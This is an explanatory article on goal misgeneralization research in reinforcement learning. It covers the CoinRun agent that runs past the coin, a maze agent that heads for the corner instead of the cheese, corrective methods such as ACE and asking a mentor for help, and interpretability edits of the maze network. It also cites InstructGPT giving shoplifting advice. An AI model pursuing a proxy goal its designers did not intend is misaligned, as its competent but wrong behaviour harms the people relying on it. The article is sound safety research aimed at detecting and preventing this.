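# Measuring goal misgeneralization in games, mazes and simulated control tasks

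## What goal misgeneralization is and how it is tested

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward in training was correct. This happens because more than one goal fits the training situations, and the system learns the wrong one. AI safety researchers study the failure because a competent system with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down. Since 2021 they have deliberately produced it in video games, mazes and other simulated worlds, where they can control what an agent encounters in training and measure what it does afterwards. The best-known example is an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun that runs past the coin, which earned it reward in training, to the right-hand end of the level.

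### Reinforcement learning in outline

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an online introduction to the field, sets out the standard vocabulary. The program that acts is the agent, and the world it acts in is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, which can be an image or a list of numbers and may show only part of the environment. The agent takes an action, and the environment changes and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights.

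The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one attempt at a game. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.999, the value in the CoinRun experiments, a reward a thousand steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

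Many of the experiments do this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced. PPO trains an actor, the policy that chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. After a batch of play, the algorithm calculates each action's advantage, A, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic had estimated. Training makes actions with positive A more likely in similar situations and actions with negative A less likely. PPO also discourages large changes in any one update. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximizes the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with positive A by more than 20% does not increase this quantity further.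 *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them.

After training, the agent does not use the critic's estimate to choose actions. It does not use the reward either, unless the designers include it in the agent's observations.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily try to maximize its reward, as Hubinger (2019) stressed in a reply to a reader of the forum post *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. Training keeps weights that produced high reward in the situations that came up, and a network can score well in those situations without tracking what its designers had in mind. Like most textbooks, Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. This wording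 accurately states the problem the algorithm is meant to solve, but it is misleading as a description of the resulting network.

### Wrong goal, missing skill, faulty reward

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in simulated office buildings. The intended goal, which the designers reward and want the robot to pursue everywhere, is to put each parcel on the desk of the person named on the label. In every training building, the recipient happens to be the only person with a desk lamp on. The robot learns to deliver without error. The company then moves it to a building where people switch their lamps on and off as they please. That building is out of distribution, meaning that it presents kinds of situations that were absent or rare in training.

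If the robot steers smoothly through the unfamiliar corridors, drives past the desk with the right name and leaves the parcel under a lamp, it shows goal misgeneralization. "Go to the lit desk" is a proxy goal because it earned about the same reward in training as the intended goal but leads to different behaviour in the new building. If the robot meets a glass door for the first time and circles in front of it until the battery runs out, it shows a capability failure, since it doesn't pursue any goal effectively.

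Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward itself. If the designers had rewarded the robot for every parcel that left its tray, it could have learned to dump parcels on the nearest desk and still collected full reward. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first paper to demonstrate goal misgeneralization by experiment, distinguishes the two problems by how much reward the unintended behaviour earns. Behaviour that comes from a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, whereas a robot that has learned to follow lamps scores poorly in the new building, because it is still rewarded only for delivering to the right desk.

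The criterion can be applied only if somebody knows what the reward would have been. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on people's preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which nevertheless gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps nearly all its training questions were innocuous, so that "give an informative answer" served as a proxy that never conflicted with the intended goal. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was at fault. The paper does not settle which explanation is correct. A game avoids this difficulty because its reward function gives a definite score in any level, including levels absent from training.

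Researchers define goal misgeneralization slightly differently. Koch and colleagues require only that the agent gets low reward in the new environment because it acts capably while appearing to optimize something else. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended goal there, which they provisionally take to mean that it could achieve the goal after a little extra tuning. Suppose the labels in the new building are in an alphabet the robot has never seen, and the robot goes to the lit desk. Koch and colleagues could count that as goal misgeneralization, whereas Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. The stricter definition better fits the underlying worry, which is about systems that could do the right thing but do something else.

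Both definitions borrow the intentional stance from philosophy. On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour, so neither definition requires the network to represent the goal explicitly. The 2022 version of the paper by Koch and colleagues adds a formal test for whether a system has a goal in this sense.

A wrong goal and a missing skill can lead to different rewards. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, alongside an expert partner who knew the order. When they turned the agent's input image upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward, although standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent kept following this partner even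 though its observations included its past reward.

### When the failure can occur

Koch and colleagues give two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skill, and some proxy must roughly match the intended goal in training but differ from it later.

An agent trained without variety tends to memorize. A robot trained in one building could learn a fixed sequence of turns, and in any other building it would fail through incompetence. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety agents need to avoid this. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, where a level is one generated instance of an environment, such as one maze layout. In almost all the games, agents overfitted badly to the small sets, and closing the gap in performance between familiar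 and new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. The researchers also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, and these agents became competent at the first several. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use.

The need for a proxy follows from underspecification, meaning that the training data and reward fit several solutions that behave differently out of distribution. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some solutions before others that fit equally well. Koch and colleagues expect training to favor simpler proxies.

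They also stress that the preconditions are necessary but not sufficient. They consider the preconditions easy to meet, because almost every real task requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

If the coin always lies at the end of the level, nothing in training shows whether the designer wanted the agent to reach the coin or the end of the level. Koch and colleagues concede that expecting the agent to learn the right goal may therefore seem unreasonable. They reply that this ambiguity is exactly the problem, since realistic environments will contain proxies that hold reliably in training and fail later. The reply is sound, but the experimenter created the perfect overlap, and an agent that goes wrong when training contained some evidence against the proxy is stronger evidence of the problem.

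### The standard test

A researcher starts with an environment whose reward is known and restricts the training levels so that the proxy and the intended goal agree. The researcher then trains the agent until it plays well. Koch and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, each taking about 30 hours on one graphics processor. After training, the researcher runs the policy in new levels where the two goals require different behaviour, and counts how often the agent pursues each. In CoinRun, Koch and colleagues recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

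Some fresh levels reveal nothing. If the coin happens to lie on the path to the end, an agent picks it up under either goal. The useful ones are distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal costs reward under the intended goal. Regret puts a number on the cost:

regret = best return possible in the level − return the policy gets there

If the best route through a level earns 10 and the policy earns 0, its regret is 10. In a level where the proxy and the intended goal coincide, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has a regret of about zero, so training on such levels does not correct the agent.

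Low reward alone is weak evidence of goal misgeneralization, because an incompetent agent also misses coins. Shah and colleagues therefore require that an agent which trained well and then behaves badly in a new setting also visibly retains its skills and is close to optimal at some non-trivial task there. To help judge this, they compare it with an agent that acts at random and one trained directly under the test conditions. Experimenters can also weaken the proxy gradually. Koch and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of the time, to find out how much contrary evidence it takes to change the result.

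A positive result shows that goal misgeneralization can happen under the chosen conditions, but not how often it happens when nobody has arranged it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples, which they built to demonstrate the failure, provide little evidence about that frequency.

### The environments

Procgen is a suite of 16 arcade-style games, including CoinRun, that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI. The agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions. A program generates each level's layout and artwork, and the placement and timing of its objects, so a researcher can fix one feature, such as the coin's position, and let everything else vary.

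A gridworld is a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time, often while observing the whole board. In one that DeepMind (2017) published, the agent must push a box out of the way to reach a green goal. It can push the box into a corner, where the box stays stuck, or to a side from which the agent can push it back. Researchers can change the walls, the number of objects or the length of an episode, and in a small grid they can often calculate the best possible return exactly.

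Atari games are old console games that researchers run in an emulator. The agent receives the screen image and chooses from a finite set of joystick moves. The games don't generate new levels, and Cobbe and colleagues object that agents repeatedly encounter nearly identical states. To create a new situation, a researcher has to alter the game, for instance by recolouring an object or changing how an opponent moves.

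MuJoCo is a physics simulator for robots and other jointed bodies. Its observations are typically lists of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, and its actions are continuous quantities. *Proximal Policy Optimization from Absolute Zero* explains a Stanford course exercise in which a robot arm must pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The policy receives about 39 numbers and sets four controls. Researchers can vary masses, friction and the positions of objects.

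### Where the experiments and the name came from

Informal discussion of the problem goes back at least to 2016. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave it a theoretical framework in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that itself searches for actions that serve some objective, and asked what follows if that learned objective differs from the training objective. Writers in this tradition use "inner alignment" for the match between the training objective and what the system learns to pursue, and "outer alignment" for the match between the reward and what the designers want.

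To demonstrate the problem, Evan Hubinger then proposed, in a forum post on concrete experiments, training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well and testing it where they diverge. On 23 September 2019 he proposed a maze experiment. In the small training mazes a green arrow marks the exit, but in a larger test maze the arrow is somewhere else. The agent might get lost, find the exit, or navigate expertly to the arrow. Within days Matthew Barnett suggested a maze of keys and chests in which only opened chests earn reward, with chests plentiful in training and keys plentiful in the test. Hubinger thought such an experiment would need a network capable of internal search. Rohin Shah disagreed, arguing that learned rules of thumb can also carry over to new situations.

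In 2021 Koch, Langosco and their co-authors carried out both ideas in Procgen and added a test in CoinRun. They used ordinary PPO agents, and their demonstrations did not depend on finding any search process inside the agents. Their first version of the maze reversed the roles in Hubinger's, making the object, a piece of cheese, the intended goal and the location the proxy. They first described the failure as one of "objective robustness", Hubinger's term. In the 2022 conference version, which lists Langosco first and is cited under that name, they switched to "goal misgeneralization", a term Shah had proposed. They did so to prevent confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two names for the same phenomenon. A paper by Shah and colleagues, also from 2022, extended the term beyond reinforcement learning to any system that learns.

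## CoinRun: an agent that runs right instead of collecting the coin

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game in which a character runs and jumps through an obstacle course to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with saws, lava and moving enemies in between that kill the character on contact. Only the coin earns reward, and a level ends when the character collects it, dies or reaches the 1,000-step limit. The designers varied almost everything else from level to level, but they always placed the coin at the end.

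### Moving the coin

Koch and colleagues trained an agent on this standard game, in which the coin is worth 10, and then ran it in new levels with the coin at a random, reachable position. The agent was an ordinary actor-critic, with a single image-processing network feeding both the actor and the critic and no memory of earlier frames. In the new levels it still jumped over pits and dodged enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It picked up the coin only when it happened to run or jump into it.

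In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post on the same project, jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) describe checking whether the failure came from something peculiar in how these researchers had trained their agent. They moved the coin and ran an agent that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had published for a different purpose in *Understanding RL Vision*. That agent had trained for about two billion time steps, ten times as long as theirs, and failed only about one standard level in 200. It too ignored the coin and went to the end. The overlap between "collect the coin" and "go right" was in the game from the start, and nobody had arranged the agent's training to produce the failure.

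Koch and colleagues suspect that training favours running right because it is such a simple rule. The agent only has to move as far right as it can and get past any obstacles. To seek the coin, it would also have to pick out a few yellow pixels and move towards them.

### Does the agent ignore the coin completely?

An agent that runs right collects many coins without aiming for them, so a raw success rate is hard to interpret. The 2022 version of the paper by Koch and colleagues therefore includes an "invisible coin" baseline, the rate at which a policy that cannot see the coin reaches the end without it. If an agent that can see the coin misses it just as often, the coin has no influence on its behaviour. Even the agent trained with no randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than the blind policy did, which suggests that the coin had some influence.

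This could mean that the agent had learned a weak attraction to the coin along with its habit of running right, or it may have run into the coin by chance on its way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and ran it in 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected the coin 55.50% of the time.

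Over 50,000 levels, sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the trained agent's surplus of 3.63 points is unlikely to be luck. But the crude policy runs into enemies and lava, and a character that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think the whole surplus could plausibly come from avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. They watched the trained agent jump up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

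Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in their replication of the experiment. They trained an agent on the standard game, then tested it with the coin visible and with the coin invisible, so its skill at avoiding hazards was the same in both tests. Its average reward was nearly identical in both. They concluded that the agent collected coins only by chance on its way to the end of the level.

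These findings do not fully agree. Armstrong and colleagues note that their success rate differs considerably from the result in the earlier paper, and say that one of its authors confirmed that the paper had used a different baseline. The studies also use different measures. One is how often an agent reaches the end of a level without the coin, which falls when the agent collects more coins but also when it dies more often on the way. Average reward depends only on the coins. Shah and colleagues' agent also had a memory and used a different learning algorithm, so it may have learned something slightly different from the original agent. On balance, an agent with standard training is at most weakly drawn to the coin.

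The crude policy's score also means that more than half of the test levels are not distinguishing levels. Without a baseline, a reader could easily mistake a 59% success rate for evidence that the agent usually pursues the coin.

### How little contrary evidence is needed

When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent reached the end without the coin in far fewer test levels. Adam Shimi, who commented on the forum post, read the graph as a threefold drop. If a policy that heads right collects over half of all randomly placed coins anyway, then running right missed the reward in only about 1% of training levels, so the agent saw even less contrary evidence than the 2% figure suggests.

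Shimi also noticed that capability failures were more frequent in agents trained with some randomly placed coins. He guessed that these agents had learned they must do something more complicated than run right, but weren't yet competent at it. This is plausible, since reaching a high ledge or turning back for a coin takes moves that an agent rarely needs when the coin is at the end. Some levels that stopped counting as goal failures may therefore have become capability failures, in which case the drop in goal failures overstates the gain in coins collected.

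Shah and colleagues instead set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length. They drew the percentage at random from a chosen range, in steps of 10, and dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid. For each range, they trained ten agents, kept the best version of each, and tested it over 1,000 episodes in unseen levels. Agents trained with the coin always at the end typically ignored a coin in the middle of a test level, but those trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% collected coins anywhere in the level.

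The two experiments include different exceptions to the pattern of coins at the end of the level. In the first, exceptions are rare but can occur anywhere. In the second, most training coins lie at least a little short of the end, but all are in the last fifth of the level. This narrow range is still enough for an agent to learn to pursue a coin near the start, probably because the agent sees only the part of the level around its character. A coin on a ledge looks much the same 80% of the way along as it does at 30%, so a habit of heading for any coin in view carries over.

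This evidence suggests that a small change to the training levels can prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, and later experiments have tried to find how much variation is needed in other environments. But someone has to think of moving the coin. CoinRun's designers wanted varied levels, and for that purpose they had no reason to vary the coin's position.

### What the actor and the critic had learned

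The failure could come from either the actor or the critic. Since the agent does not use the critic's estimate to choose actions, the critic could have learned that coins are valuable while the actor learned only to run right.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect this. Hilton and colleagues traced which parts of the image raised or lowered the critic's estimate in their agent, and found a feature inside the network that responded to coins. Coins tended to raise the estimate. In one level the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one time step. But they studied standard levels, where the coin and the end of the level always appear together.

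jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin moved, and found that the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. Their search for a coin-detecting feature was inconclusive. Several features responded to coins, but some of them also responded to saws or coloured ground. Jacob Hilton pointed out a complication in reply. His team's agent had learned on the original CoinRun, whereas the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares that display the character's speed. The agent was therefore facing more changes than the position of the coin.

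In a more direct test from the 2022 paper, Koch and colleagues compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the output, and the wall at the end of the level mattered at least as much as the coin. They caution that these pixel maps are hard to read and that the coin may still have some importance. The critic's reliance on the wall is to be expected, because it learns to predict reward and the wall was a perfect predictor in training.

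To test whether the actor pursued what the critic valued, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin lies in training. An actor that shared the critic's goal would stay there or come back after passing through the wall. The character reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, so the underlying rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 3%.

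The comparison of critic values rules out the possibility that the agent valued the coin correctly but failed to act on it. The permeable wall test shows that the actor's behaviour is better described as moving right than as seeking the wall, where it normally ends up because the wall stops it. The network as a whole is therefore not pursuing the single wrong goal of reaching the wall. Koch and colleagues call this "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" and add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

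The training levels help explain the mismatch. Each ended as soon as the character touched the coin, so the actor never had a reason to learn to stop at the wall. In levels with a solid wall, "move right" and "go to the end" predict almost the same behaviour, so researchers had to change the game further to tell them apart. Any goal inferred from behaviour depends on which situations the researchers try.

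### Giving the agent two hypotheses about its reward

Placing coins at random in training works if the designers foresee the problem. Armstrong and colleagues, several of whom worked at a British startup called Aligned AI, looked for a method that could correct the agent after it had encountered the new levels, without giving it any reward there. "The coin gives reward" and "the right-hand end gives reward" explain the training data equally well, so their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) keeps both explanations.

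The agent first trains on standard levels, where it learns which situations bring reward. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps of each level, without reward labels. ACE compares these images with the training data and produces two candidate reward functions, which in this case corresponded to going right and getting the coin.

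The agent can then be "prudent" and maximize the average of the two candidate reward functions. Alternatively, the system shows a person two images, each scoring highly under one candidate, and the person picks the one that deserves the reward. The agent then trains for 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin | Difference from the crude policy |
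|---|---|---|
| Crude policy that heads right | 55.50% | none |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | +3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | +9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | +16.20 points |

Individual levels show changes in behaviour that the averages alone do not. In the level where the standard agent jumped endlessly against the wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another level, a coin lay near some monsters. The standard agent stayed at the left, while the ACE agent went straight to the coin and finished the level before the monsters reached it.

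Armstrong and colleagues say that the method uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true in that the game never gave the agent a reward there, but the person's choice between two images tells the system which reward is correct, which the training data could not. ACE turns an unnoticed ambiguity into a question that a person can answer at a glance. The prudent agent, which acts without that answer, achieved a little over 60% of the full improvement over the crude policy.

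The result is hard to assess further because ACE is proprietary and the paper does not explain how the algorithm arrives at its two candidates, which is the difficult step. Many features differ between any two sets of images, and a useful method has to single out the coin instead of, say, the background colour. Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that a patent was pending and that Stuart Armstrong, the company's co-founder, had seen good progress with half as many new levels. Armstrong hoped eventually to need no new levels, so that a system would find the right objective the first time it met something unfamiliar. The published test covers one game with one known ambiguity, and even the best agent failed to collect the coin in 28% of levels.

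### Asking a mentor for help

Another approach leaves the agent's goal unchanged and tries to make the agent hand over control when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this with two PPO agents in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. The weak agent had trained on standard CoinRun, and the expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The weak agent played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that time step.

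Deciding when to ask for help is difficult. Trinh and colleagues first tried using the weak agent's own uncertainty. At each step the agent assigns a probability to every available action, and it might be expected to spread these probabilities widely when it doesn't know what to do. They tested five measures of this uncertainty, such as the probability of the most likely action. To set a threshold, they recorded each measure during play on standard levels, and had the agent ask for help when the value fell among, for example, the most uncertain 20% of those recorded. They compared methods at equal rates of asking, since any method looks better if the expert plays more of the game.

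The agent did better with any of the five measures than it did without help, and the measures performed about equally well. But it asked for help mostly when it had reached the right-hand wall and the level had not ended. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, although that was the only difference between the new levels and the old ones. For an actor that runs right, the coin does not affect which action is best for getting to the end, so the probabilities stay concentrated on running and jumping.

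Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect unfamiliar observations directly with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores how unusual a new observation is by its distance from the centre. The method barely outperformed the uncertainty measures when applied to the raw game image, perhaps because the coin occupies so few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. It did better on the weak agent's internal features, taken from the next-to-last layer of its network. Even then, they found no connection between when the agent asked for help and when a coin appeared in the middle of the level.

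An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did better than agents using any of the five uncertainty measures and about as well as one using Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it did better because it asked earlier. Random requests are spread across the whole level, so the expert can steer the character towards the coin before it has run past. This result undercuts the claim that the agent's uncertainty helps with goal misgeneralization, because the extra coins came from having an expert play some of the moves, and the uncertainty measures timed those moves worse than random requests did.

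To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the altered levels. At every step, each controller selected either the weak agent or the expert to act. One received the game image as input, and the other received only the weak agent's internal features. Both did far better than the earlier methods and outperformed the expert playing alone. The controller with the image called the expert in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller with the internal features called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin present and 13.4% without one. It tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins lay, and its decisions did not appear to depend on the coin.

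Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, no method that reads this state can detect that the coin has moved. Hilton and colleagues had found a coin-detecting feature in their agent, but the two findings can both be right. Hilton and colleagues looked at the third of five convolutional layers, which do the early processing of the image, while Trinh and colleagues took their features from near the output. A network may represent the coin in its early layers and lose this information before the output. The two teams also studied different agents, and nobody has checked every layer of a single agent for information about the coin.

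Detecting the need for help is hard even when the agent's goal is not the problem. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, penalizing the agent for each step of help. Their version of CoinRun changed the difficulty of the levels but left the coin at the end, so it tested for missing skill. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. In 15 of the 19 environments, controllers that saw the raw observations outperformed those that relied only on the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

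## A maze agent that heads for the corner, seen from inside its network

The CoinRun agent learned to move in a direction rather than toward an object. Procgen's maze game can test whether an agent has learned to reach an object or a place. The agent, drawn as a mouse, starts in the bottom left corner, receives an image of the maze and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. In the standard game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also contains the permeable wall test, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

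### Widening the region where the cheese appears

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed randomly in a square region at the top right of the maze. The region's sides ranged from 1 to about 15 squares long, on a 25 × 25 grid. In all but the smallest region, an agent that always went to the corner would have missed the cheese in some training mazes.

As the region widened, the agents improved in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but more slowly than the researchers expected. They report that the agent relied on location "until the region is quite large" but do not say at what size it stopped.

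Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analysed the same networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Agents trained with a region of 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 never pursued cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. All thirteen agents with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 sometimes did, but they were less likely to reach the cheese the farther it was from the corner. Location had some influence even with the 15 × 15 region, which covers 36% of the full grid. These comparisons rest on only about 550 mazes per agent.

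In CoinRun, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. The maze agent probably needs more variety because its image shows the whole maze, so it can tell when the cheese is in an unfamiliar part. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that ordinary training led to low returns at every region size in a gridworld version of the maze, where only some training levels moved the cheese within the wider region.

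### When the agent takes the cheese

Mini and colleagues focused on the agent trained with a 5 × 5 region, a network with 3.5 million parameters, and ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes. These mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the top right corner start out the same and usually split at a square where the agent has to choose between them, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They discarded mazes without a decision square, since an agent heading for the corner would reach the cheese anyway, and mazes with the cheese in the training region. This left 5,239 runs.

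The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the unfamiliar mazes. In most of the other runs it went towards the corner, though in some it reached neither the corner nor the cheese. Luck explains little of the agent's success, unlike the 59% success rate in CoinRun, because the agent has to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese. An agent trained with a 5 × 5 region therefore usually does what its designers wanted.

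To find out what the choice depended on, Mini and colleagues tested eleven features of the maze, most of them distances between landmarks. Many of these distances rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The researchers repeated the analysis on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three features whose effect never changed direction. They then fitted a logistic regression:

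log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

Here p is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ are all negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances increases.

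The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so the regression on the three distances makes a little under two fifths fewer errors. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since the agent picks its actions at random according to the network's probabilities.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Removing it lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two variables lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a forum discussion, Monte M, a co-author, plotted the agent's success against the position of the cheese. The agent always succeeded when the cheese was inside the 5 × 5 training region, and its success rate declined unevenly outside it. Monte M cautioned that the plot is not direct evidence of causality.

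Mini and colleagues also infer from the effect of d₃, the straight-line distance, that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the pursuit. An agent that cared only about reward would count steps instead, because walls make the straight-line distance irrelevant. The d₃ effect is the least secure of the three they report. Among the thirteen agents trained with other regions, its coefficient was zero in three and positive in one, whereas the other two coefficients were negative in all thirteen.

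### Finding the channels that track the cheese

The network processes its image in layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels. Each number in a grid is called an activation and depends mainly on the corresponding part of the image. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and watched which channels changed. In channel 55, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese. They picked out eleven channels that behaved this way by eye.

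A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does. To test for an effect, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those from a second maze. If the channels affect the agent only by carrying the cheese's location, the swap should not change its behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

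Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese locations differed and 11% of the time when they matched. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the cheese's location, but other information in them also affects it.

A second test averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and used randomly chosen channels as a control.

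| Channels replaced | Second maze has cheese in the same place | Second maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the location of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But more than two thirds of their effect remained when the location was the same, and Mini and colleagues concede that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. One reason may be that the average includes many squares where the agent has no real choice, which would hide large changes at a few junctions.

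### Redirecting the agent

If the agent uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false signal there should draw it elsewhere. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze and set the single corresponding activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It sometimes ignored the false signal too, especially when the chosen square was far from the route to the top right corner.

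To measure this control, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight to each square. They took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, so that long and short paths could be compared:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

where πᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i and t is the number of steps. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. For scale, ten moves in a row at these probabilities would succeed about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time. An agent can also arrive after a detour, so these figures understate how often it gets there, but they show that the control is loose. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, from which the researchers conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

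### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also changed all 32,768 activations at once. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the agent at its starting square, first with the cheese present and then without it. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get the "cheese vector". They then subtracted this fixed vector from the network's activations at every step as the agent moved through the maze.

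Subtracting the vector at the starting square trivially restores the exact activations of a maze without cheese. The agent's activations are different at every other square, so the vector might not have a sensible effect there. But over 100 mazes, subtracting it greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, while adding it had no effect.

The vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese lay within about two tiles of its position in the first maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from registering cheese at one particular place. The distance limit supports this, because removing the agent's attraction to cheese in general should work wherever the cheese was. In some mazes the agent behaved just as it did when they deleted the cheese from the image, although in at least one it did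 not. Their conclusion would also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the agent can already see the cheese.

They built a "top-right vector" in a similar way. They edited a maze so that an open path reached its extreme top right square, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes.

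### Several goals or one?

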